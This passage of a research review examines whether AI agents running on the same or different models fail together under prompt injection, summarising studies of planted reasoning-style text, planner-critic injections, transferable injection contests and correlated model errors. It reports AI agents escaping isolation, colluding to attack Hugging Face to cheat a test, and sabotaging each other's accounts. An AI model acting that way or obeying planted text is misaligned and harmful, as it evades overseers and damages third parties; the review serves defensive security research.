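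If a noisy judge labels the outcomes, two copies that behaved identically will sometimes get different labels, and φ, the correlation between them, will look lower than it is. Some of the tests' comparisons also used as few as ten texts, so a single changed verdict could move a rate by ten percentage points.

Attackers can also test texts repeatedly. Monteuuis and colleagues found that keeping only texts that had succeeded ten times in a row raised success rates under the strict count by 12 to 30 points. Part of this gain probably comes from picking responses that the judge always labels as harmful.

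Some tests switch off randomness. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), this is useful as a control but hides variation that occurs under ordinary settings. Its experiments sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times at a normal temperature. A single run per text cannot distinguish an attack that works 30% of the time from one that works 90% of the time, and that difference determines φ.

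### Does a model trust its own writing more?

In a same-model system, the subagent reads a brief written by a copy of itself. If models find their own style more credible, the subagent would be easier to persuade than one running on a different model. Most research on this question concerns ratings and choices, and the results are mixed.

LLM judges sometimes favor their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that judges scoring answers against a checklist favored their own outputs, most clearly when they recognized them as their own. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that controlling for the quality of the answers and the judge removes part of this bias. In its own test, models predicted how well research ideas would work and were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other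 models' ideas. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models from four families would accept correct fixes to drafts. The model that had written a draft was no more reluctant to accept a fix than a fresh model that had not seen the draft being written.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models clearly preferred model-written text. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time. But the models preferred their own text to other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The experiment would probably have detected a preference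 of 3.4 points or more. If this result carries over to the briefs an orchestrator writes for its subagents, a subagent on a different model would favour the orchestrator's prose about as much as one on the same model would.

Żatuchin also reanalysed a smaller experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Models favoured their own passages by about 15 points. However, a model's own passage also repeats its existing knowledge, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for its own style from agreement with the content. Such agreement could lead both copies to accept the same false claim, since a claim that fits one copy's knowledge will also fit the other's.

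For instructions, the best evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who tested six OpenAI models with planted text that imitated the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Ordinary planted commands got agents to upload a private file at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. With the imitation reasoning, the rates were between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, rewriting the same arguments without the style of model reasoning reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%, so style does affect whether a model acts on a text.

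The results from Ye and colleagues are a good reason to worry about planted text that an orchestrator copies to its subagents. Text that passes for the orchestrator's own reasoning would also pass for the reasoning of a subagent on the same model, and might be less convincing to a model with a different style. The results are weaker evidence about planted orders that the orchestrator restates in its brief. Ye and colleagues compared text in the model's reasoning style with neutral text, not one model's writing with another's, and a brief is normally plain prose.

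A direct test would have several models write the same harmful brief and give every version to a subagent on each model. The results would need to be adjusted for how persuasive each writer is and how easily each subagent is fooled in general. If subagents still refused briefs from their own model less often, a same-model system would have an additional weakness. The test would also have to control what the subagent is told about the sender. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models given false identities showed preferences that followed the assigned identity, not their real one.

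## Have agents on the same model been seen to fail together?

Agents on one model can fail alike because they share a weakness or because they influence each other. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate failure modes, which they call monoculture collapse and conformity bias. Monoculture collapse comes from the design of the system and can happen even if the agents never communicate. In their example, five variants of one base model check payments for fraud. The base model consistently misreads a pattern in a new type of fraud, so all five approve the fraudulent payments. In conformity bias, one agent states something confidently, the others agree and build on it, and the group becomes sure of a claim that no member had much confidence in at first.

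Shared weaknesses and conformity need different remedies. Running the agents on different models may remove a shared weakness, but a persuasive message can still win over agents on several models. Having each agent reach a verdict before it sees the others' reduces conformity, but copies with the same weakness will still make the same mistake.

Reid and colleagues suggest looking for a shared weakness by giving every agent the same cases separately and comparing the answers. If all of them confidently miss the same new type of fraud, they probably share a blind spot. A tester can look for conformity by asking one agent a question both alone and alongside invented answers from other agents, then measuring how much its answer changes. Reid and colleagues warn that automatic measures of similarity can overstate diversity, because two agents may express the same idea in different words.

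An orchestrator always influences its subagent, since the brief is the subagent's main source of information. A tester can separate this influence from a shared weakness by first showing the attack to each agent alone, and then letting the orchestrator brief the subagent. If both agents fail in the first test, that suggests a shared weakness. Any further failures in the second test come from the brief.

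Evidence of either kind was scarce until recently. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer Gradient Institute published after its risk report, describes monoculture collapse as largely a theoretical concern in mid-2025. It argues that evidence has since begun to confirm the pattern, but the study it cites compared the errors of different models on benchmark questions and did not test copies of one model under attack. The explainer also recommends treating unanimity in unfamiliar situations as a possible warning, since agents that are all wrong in the same way look the same to a monitor as agents that are all right.

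### A planner and a critic on one model

The preprint *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing an orchestrator and a second agent under attack. Its experiment used three agents on the same model. A planner, which does the orchestrator's job, turned the user's goal into a list of steps, and an executor carried them out with simulated tools. A critic then compared the goal with the plan and the results, and labelled the plan "aligned", "drifted" or "unsafe". The critic is the second check, and it has an advantage over the subagent in the supplier example because it is given the user's goal.

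The attacker could add one text to the material the planner read. The four types of attack were replacing the user's goal, imposing a new first step, supplying false facts and changing the planner's role. Wang tried them on nine models and four tasks: a financial report, medical information, help with code and a travel plan. The experiment had 3,479 runs, and Wang also ran each task without an attack for comparison.

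With Llama-3.3-70B, the critic approved every attacked plan. With GPT-4o, it approved 95% of the plans when the attack replaced the goal and all of them under the other three attacks.

The attacks did change the plans. Wang measured the edit distance between attacked and clean plans, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). For these two models, the averages by attack type ranged from 0.45 to 0.77. Two outside judge models, which did not see the critic's verdict, also rated how well the approved plans matched the user's goal. Clean plans scored 1.00, while approved plans scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama.

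Wang concludes that one injection biases the planner and the critic at the same time, and that redundancy on a single model provides no protection against attacks on planning. The experiment cannot establish the first claim, and the results for the other models contradict the second.

### What counted as a successful attack

Wang counts an attack as successful when the critic labels the plan "drifted" or "unsafe", though most readers would say that the critic had caught the attack. GPT-5 had the highest "attack success rate" of the nine models, 68%, which means that a critic on GPT-5 flagged 68% of the attacked plans that a planner on GPT-5 had written. Wang infers from this rate that more capable models are more vulnerable. But edit distance, which does not depend on the critic, averaged about 0.54 for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so by that measure the attacks changed their plans about equally.

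On several models, a second copy acting as a critic offered some protection. The clearest example is Qwen-Plus, whose critic flagged 57% of attacked plans and none of the clean ones. GPT-5's critic caught more attacks but also raised false alarms. It flagged 52% of clean travel plans, 17% of clean financial plans and almost no clean plans for the other two tasks, an average of 18% across the four tasks.

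The critics did worst when the attack supplied false facts. GPT-5's critic flagged 90% of plans with a replaced goal but 40% of plans based on false facts, and no other model's critic flagged more than 40% of the latter. In the financial task, GPT-5's critic flagged 15% of plans based on false facts, a slightly lower rate than the 17% for clean plans. A critic can know the user's goal and still not know that a fact is wrong, as with the false address in the supplier example.

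The definition also makes one of Wang's comparisons misleading, because the attack success rate counts plans that got through when there is no critic, but plans that were flagged when there is one. The rate was 100% when Wang removed the critic, since nothing could block an altered plan, and 4% with a critic on GPT-4o. That critic approved 96% of the attacked plans, so the lower rate does not mean it gave good protection.

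### Did the shared weights blind the critic?

As Wang describes the setup, the critic reads the user's goal, the plan and the executor's results but never the planted text, so that text cannot fool it directly. Shared weights could still matter if a model finds its own altered plans more convincing than another model would. Wang did not test this, which would have required a critic on a different model with the same prompt and material.

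The outside judges are the nearest substitute. Wang states that neither judge shared a model with the attacked systems, but one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, also ran one of the two attacked systems. The average scores of 0.80 and 0.68 came from the main judge, DeepSeek-V3.1. Wang reports that both judges scored the attacked plans substantially lower than clean ones, and that their scores had a correlation of 0.94.

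If that holds for Llama's own plans, Llama detected a problem as a judge in plans it had approved as a critic. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the instructions or the material. The critic read the plan and the executor's results and chose one of three labels, while the judge read only the goal and the plan and gave a score between 0 and 1.

The gap is only partly explained by the critic giving labels while the judges gave scores. A plan that a judge scores at 0.80 might reasonably count as "aligned" if the only alternatives are "drifted" and "unsafe". But the critic also rated how far each plan had strayed from the goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and its average ratings for the two models were between 0.00 and 0.03, while the judges' scores imply deviations of 0.20 and 0.32.

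An average of 0.80 could mean that every GPT-4o plan drifted a little, or that one plan in five went completely wrong and the rest were fine. In the second case, the critic was right to approve most of the plans and failed only on the few that the attack had changed. Wang doesn't give the spread of the scores. Wang also doesn't report, for each run, whether the attack misled the planner and whether the critic then missed it, so the results can't be used to calculate φ for the joint-miss formula.

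Wang also tested three other checks that ran on the attacked model. In self-critique, the model judged whether its own plan served the goal. A safety check classified each step as safe or unsafe. A goal check rated how closely each step matched the user's original request. According to Wang's text, self-critique detected no attacks on GPT-4o or Llama, but the results in the appendix differ. The table shows the share of attacked plans that each check flagged, averaged over the four types of attack.

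| Check on the attacked model | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 1% | 0% | 57% |
| Self-critique | 4% | 64% | 89% |
| Safety check | 25% | 0% | 64% |
| Goal check | 43% | 13% | 73% |

With Llama, the critic flagged nothing, while self-critique flagged 64% of attacked plans, including every plan in which the attack had replaced the goal. If the shared weights made Llama unable to detect these attacks, self-critique should have failed too. The GPT-4o results fit Wang's account better, since three of the four checks flagged at most a quarter of the attacked plans. But GPT-4o's goal check still flagged 75% of the plans with an imposed first step.

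These figures are rough. The self-critique and safety-check results come from 20 runs for each model and type of attack, and Wang does not report how often self-critique, the safety check or the goal check flagged clean plans. A check that flags almost everything would also score well in the table. Still, the results show that a same-model check's performance can depend heavily on what the developer asks it to do.

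### The detector on a different model

Wang proposes adding a second planner that runs on a model from a different family. It receives the user's goal without the planted text and writes its own plan. If the edit distance between the two plans exceeds 0.4, the system flags the attacked plan. This detector flagged about 70% of GPT-4o's attacked plans and 94% of Llama's, far more than the critics did. Wang takes this as evidence that security requires a mixture of models.

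The second planner runs on a different model from the first, and it doesn't receive the planted text. The second difference alone might explain the result, because the planted text can't mislead a planner that never receives it. A second copy of GPT-4o given only the user's goal might have done just as well. Wang did not run that test, so the detector's success doesn't show that changing the model helped.

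The results for DeepSeek-R1 also raise doubts about the detector. Wang reports that the attacks left R1's plans unchanged, with an edit distance of 0.00 for every type of attack, but the detector still flagged every plan. If the plans were unchanged, every flag was a false alarm, and the detector was reacting to ordinary differences between two models' plans. Wang calculated detection rates only for attacked plans and gives no false-alarm rate for clean ones.

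Plans vary even without an attack. In clean runs, the average edit distance was 0.20 for Llama, 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for OpenAI's o1, and it reached 0.54 for o1's financial reports. These figures apparently compare plans by the same model, and plans by two different models would probably differ more. Attacked plans averaged 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for Llama, which supports Wang's claim that the attacks altered the plans. But the variation in clean runs suggests that the detector's threshold of 0.4 would flag many clean plans.

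R1's edit distance was exactly 0.00 on all four tasks, with and without an attack, whereas every other model's clean plans varied on at least two tasks. Wang attributes this to R1 reasoning through its material before it plans. The software may instead have failed to record R1's plans and compared empty ones. That would also explain why the detector flagged them all, since an empty plan is completely different from a real one. Wang doesn't discuss this possibility, and the published results don't show which explanation is right. Until someone checks, R1's results are weak evidence that reasoning models resist such attacks.

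On two models released in 2024, a same-model critic approved nearly all of the plans that an attack had altered, so it would have given developers almost no protection. But the experiment doesn't show that a critic on another model would have done better.

### How alike copies behave without an attacker

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents running on its Claude models. Most of the experiments involved no attacker, but they provide some of the most direct evidence of how similarly copies of a model behave. Anthropic observes that agents with similar contexts, software and models take very similar actions even when they have many options.

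In one experiment, agents on the same model had to build a computer game together. In an early version of the experiment, all 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for a branch, a separate working copy of the code. They had little chance to influence each other before choosing, so the shared model and instructions are the most likely cause.

In another experiment, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on the subject. Several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs presumably had no contact, so they are even less likely to have influenced each other. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents who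 chose similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

A choice that is reasonable for one agent can cause a collective failure when similar agents all make it. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents also all betrayed each other at the same time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They could communicate in that game, so they may have influenced each other rather than chosen the same strategy out of shared habits.

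Anthropic chose these cases as illustrations and did not report how often each occurred across all runs. It also had no comparison group of agents on different models, so the experiments can't show how much of the similarity came from sharing a model. Agents on different models might also pick the same obvious branch name. Anthropic expects less similarity in real deployments, where agents have different backgrounds and do not all run on Claude. An orchestrator and its subagent have different contexts, so their choices should match less often than those of 30 agents with the same prompt.

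In another Anthropic experiment, copies of the same model found different security flaws in 15 open-source software projects when given different instructions. In one setup, 45 agents with the same prompt worked as a group, shared a forum, and chose where to look. In the other, agents worked alone, each searching an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the lone agents found 21, but the group used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. The group still missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the lone agents found. A second copy can find flaws the first missed if it looks in a different place, though finding flaws in code is a different task from noticing a harmful order.

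Copies of a model do not necessarily trust each other. Anthropic had three agents on the same model rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they locked each other's accounts and shut down each other's programs. Anthropic ran 120 such conflicts per model. With Mythos 5, a later model, 98% ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 most ended by force or never ended. The shared model seems to have produced the same mistaken suspicion in all three agents. A subagent is in a different position because it has been told to take orders from its orchestrator, whereas these agents had conflicting tasks and had not been told about each other.

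### What agents accept from each other

Anthropic also tested how well Claude models detect an unreliable source. In each run, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources because it couldn't observe the situation itself. One source lied at a fixed rate. The reports partly overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions between them. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

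Newer models did better. As the dishonest source became more active, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The sources followed a script instead of running on a model, so shared weights can't explain the errors. The test measures only the sources' influence, and it shows that a dishonest source can mislead some models even when they have the evidence to expose it.

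An ordinary subagent often has only its brief to go on. It would need a second source, such as the user's original request, before the skill that Anthropic measured could help.

In another test, groups of four agents on the same model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two investments. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these private facts showed which option was right. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions per model.

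A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the model could solve the problem. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. The groups failed because agents kept their private facts to themselves or gave way to the apparent consensus.

Using different models might not help with this kind of failure, because it results from how the group divides and shares information. Delegation also divides information, as when the subagent in the supplier example gets the order without the user's request.

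Anthropic points out that doing better on one test can mean doing worse on the other. A general instruction to be skeptical could make an agent more suspicious of every source. The agent would then catch the liar more often, but it might also dismiss the one colleague who knows the decisive fact.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents on one model joining in the same harmful act happened in July 2026, when some of the agents OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran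 on one unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents started and stopped at different times, so some of the other 500, which did not take part, had probably finished before the attack began rather than refused to join. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it. At least one agent stayed out because it considered the activity malicious, so agents with the same weights did not all behave the same way.

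The incident doesn't show whether the agents failed together because they shared a weakness or because they influenced one another. They had the same kind of task, which was often impossible to complete honestly, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that they recognized the attack as outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some of that inclination may come from training, since one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined, so the behavior was not limited to one set of weights.

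## Do models from different developers fail independently?

A mixed-model system protects better than a same-model system only if its models make different mistakes. Developers train their models separately, but on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so their models could have similar weaknesses. Most research on this question has looked at ordinary errors, such as wrong exam answers, bad forecasts and faulty programs. Fewer researchers have tested whether an attack that works on one developer's model also works on another's.

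### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and the researchers graded 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

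Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often two models on the leaderboards gave the same answer when both were wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random picks. Agreement was above the random rate for every pair of models on Hugging Face's leaderboard and for 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

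Random picking is a weak baseline for agreement, though, because exam writers choose wrong options that tempt people who half know the material. Two unprepared students would often pick the same one too, so some of the agreement above chance probably comes from the questions and not from anything the models share.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often than two with different architectures. On Helm, the company effect was only 2.2 points, and on the résumés it was too small to distinguish from chance.

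According to the published estimates for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share wrong answers 13.5 points more often than an average pair. That is about six times the effect of a shared developer. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same calculation gives 5 points, slightly less than the effect of a shared developer.

Models from different developers can also make nearly the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Combining them would have added almost no variety, at least on exam questions.

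These figures measure whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but the joint miss rate depends on how often both are wrong at once. A subagent that receives a harmful brief can fail only by complying, so two fooled agents always make the same mistake. The figures matter more for false facts, because a planted claim that fits a misconception both models share could get past both.

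### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

A fair comparison of how often two models err on the same questions has to allow for their accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Two independent models that are each 50% accurate agree on 50%. Raw agreement would make the accurate pair look much more alike, but error consistency is 0 for both pairs because each pair's observed agreement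 equals its chance agreement. Error consistency equals φ when the two models have the same error rate.

Goel and colleagues changed this measure in two ways and called the result CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so a model that barely prefers one answer does not count the same as a model that is certain of it. For each question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its probabilities. For questions with n options, chance agreement is

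q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (n − 1)

where q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions and agree 75% of the time. If each gives the correct option an average probability of 80%, chance would produce 65% agreement, and CAPA is 0.28. If each gives it 50%, chance would produce only 33% agreement, and CAPA is 0.63. The same raw agreement is much stronger evidence of shared mistakes in the less accurate pair.

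Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard, using two sets of questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both overall and within individual subjects.

Kim and colleagues used the same leaderboard, so the two papers confirm each other less strongly than they seem to. Helm covers other models, so it is the more independent check, and accurate models shared more errors there too. This is worrying for anyone building a mixed-model system from the best available models, because those models' errors may overlap the most.

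Overlap could increase simply because models improve on easy cases, as in the 90/10 example. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their trend and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

### Judges that share the mistake

When one model checks another's work, shared errors make the checker too lenient. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company judge the other models by comparing their answers with its own. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Every judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

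Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of judging. They had 39 models write free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, and nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

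Judges favored similar models even when another company had made them. Across nine judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its CAPA similarity to the judge was 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant. They caution that this does not prove that similarity causes the favoritism. That would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

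The earlier research on whether judges favor their own work suggested using a judge from another company. If Goel and colleagues are right, that is only a partial remedy, since the other company's model may approve many of the same errors. However, marking an exam answer differs from approving an agent's plan, and neither study included an attacker.

### Forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 already settled yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro calculated each model's error as its forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

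Some models had probably seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty. The average correlation hardly changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

The correlation of 0.77 may make the three models look more alike than they are, because the outcome of a question enters every model's error. An event that surprises all the models pushes their errors in the same direction. If yes and no are equally likely, and two models produce forecasts unrelated to the outcome and to each other, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86. Real forecasts contain information about the outcome, so this example exaggerates the effect, but a high correlation does not by itself show a shared flaw.

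Spiro compares the result with the correlation between human forecasters' errors, which is typically 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from a 2014 publication, before Metaculus existed, so it can't describe the same questions. A comparison with individual people forecasting these 568 events would be more informative.

All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, so they at least erred in the same direction on average. The Metaculus community was much more accurate, with a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

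### Programs written by different models

Faulty programs are closer to the security problem, because a program either passes a test or fails it, so φ applies directly. Ron and colleagues repeated the missile-launch experiment with AI agents and also calculated φ for pairs of programs, which they could do only for the 21 programs that failed at least one test. The rows for programs in the same language follow from their totals by subtraction.

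| Pair of programs | Pairs | Failed on exactly the same tests | φ of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 52 | 65% | 12% |
| Different agents | 158 | 55% | 32% |
| Same language | 64 | 63% | 25% |
| Different languages | 146 | 55% | 27% |

Most of the agents, which here are coding products, ran one developer's models. Claude Code ran Anthropic's and Codex ran OpenAI's, for instance, so changing the agent nearly always meant changing the developer. Changing the agent helped a little. Pairs from different agents were more likely to have no overlap in their failures, but more than half still failed on identical tests. Changing the programming language made even less difference.

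Sixteen of the 21 programs failed on exactly the same tests. This follows from the 121 identical pairs, because two programs that both match a third must match each other, and that total is only possible with a group of 16. The group included programs in all three languages and from several agents.

Ron and colleagues found the likely cause in the code. Two of the conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle contains them. Models from different developers made this same plausible mistake. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent whose accepted programs never failed.

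Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, ran a much larger test. They asked 14 models to solve three small mathematical tasks in C, C++, Java and Pascal, and collected up to 24,800 programs per task. They also collected programs that people had submitted to an online contest site before language models were common. Then they measured how much safer it is to run two programs and count a failure only if both fail, which corresponds to an attack that has to get past two checks.

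Almeida and colleagues divided the average failure rate of single programs by the failure rate of pairs. A factor of 1,000 means that when one program fails, the other also fails in about one case in 1,000. If programs that each fail once in 10,000 tests failed independently, the factor would be 10,000. The researchers discarded the least reliable programs step by step to compare pairs at the same average failure rate.

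| Programs in the pair | "3n+1" task, each failing once in 10,000 tests | "Factovisors" task, each failing once in 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two by people | 168 | 212 |
| Two by models | 3,345 | 119 |
| One by a person, one by a model | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The researchers drew the two model-written programs from a pool of 14 models, so the programs usually came from different models. Their failures still overlapped much more than chance would produce. On the second task, a model's program failed once in 100,000 tests overall, but in about one in 119 of the tests where another model's program had failed.

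In both tasks, pairing a human-written program with a model-written one worked better than pairing two of the same kind. For some sets of programs in the first task, the mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, as Littlewood and Miller's theory allows. On 3,725 of that task's 5,000 tests, human-written programs failed about 43% of the time and commercial models' programs about 2.5%. The failures of open-weight models' programs were much more similar to those of human-written programs.

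On the third task, the models shared a weakness that people did not have. Programs by commercial models failed more than 20% of the time on 98 of the 99 tests, and those by open-weight models did so on all 99, compared with only a few tests for people's programs. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models' programs did not follow the exact output format.

Writing the two programs in different languages gave mixed results. In the first task, pairing model-written C++ and Java programs improved reliability by a factor of 44,378 when each program failed once in 20,000 tests, which is more than independent failures would give. In the second task, the factor was only 349 at a failure rate of one in 10,000, far less than independent failures would give and also less than the 817 for programs written by people. Almeida and colleagues warn that at very low failure rates a single remaining fault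 can dominate the results and inflate the apparent gains.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

Ordinary errors are only indirect evidence about attacks, because two models could make the same mistakes in geometry and still fall for different prompt injections. The best direct evidence comes from public contests run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants planted text in e-mails, files and web pages read by agents on 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and concealed it from the user. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

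Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The reruns measured how often an attack that fooled one model also fooled another, which is close to P(R | O) for copied text.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | Over 10% on every model except Opus 4.5, where it was 1–5% |
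| Qwen3 VL 235B | 25–64% on the more vulnerable models, 1% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5 |

Attacks that had fooled GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 two to ten times as often as the average attempt on Opus 4.5, so the models did not fail independently. But the overlap between different models could be far smaller than the overlap between copies of the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the model each had originally fooled, the attacks worked again on the Claude and GPT models at least half the time.

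We can estimate φ for two copies of Opus 4.5 from the rerun figure. If 0.5% of attempts fool one copy, and half of those also fool a second, φ is about 0.5. This estimate is crude because the 0.5% includes participants' early drafts and only 44 of the rerun attacks came from Opus, but it is one of the few available for copies of a model under attack.

Attacks that worked on the strongest models also worked on many other models, while attacks that worked on the weakest rarely worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness. That may be right, but some asymmetry would appear anyway because the models' attack success rates are so different. For example, if 0.5% of attacks fool Opus 4.5, 8.5% fool Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 60% of those that fool Opus also fool Gemini, then 0.3% of all attacks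 fool both. Only 3.5% of the attacks that fool Gemini would then also fool Opus.

Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model and try it on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model and switched off the reasoning mode of most models. Attackers could see the agent's conversation before the planted text, an advantage they would rarely have in practice.

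The contest provides suggestive evidence that models from the same developer share vulnerabilities. Among attacks that had worked on other models, only those that had worked on Sonnet 4.5, also made by Anthropic, succeeded against Opus more than 10% of the time. However, Sonnet was one of the hardest models to fool, so the attacks that worked on it may have been stronger in general. Attacks that had worked on Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model, succeeded against Opus less than 10% of the time. Google's models also differed from each other, with the rerun attacks succeeding 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, though participants had developed none of these attacks on Gemini 3 Pro.

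An earlier Gray Swan contest, held in spring 2025, gave clearer evidence that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, have similar weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, more than 60,000 of them successful. Attacks worked best on the model they were designed for. Attacks designed for robust models again transferred more widely than those designed for weak ones. Unlike the later contest, this one also let participants attack agents directly in conversation.

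An attacker may not need to write a new attack for each model. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models.

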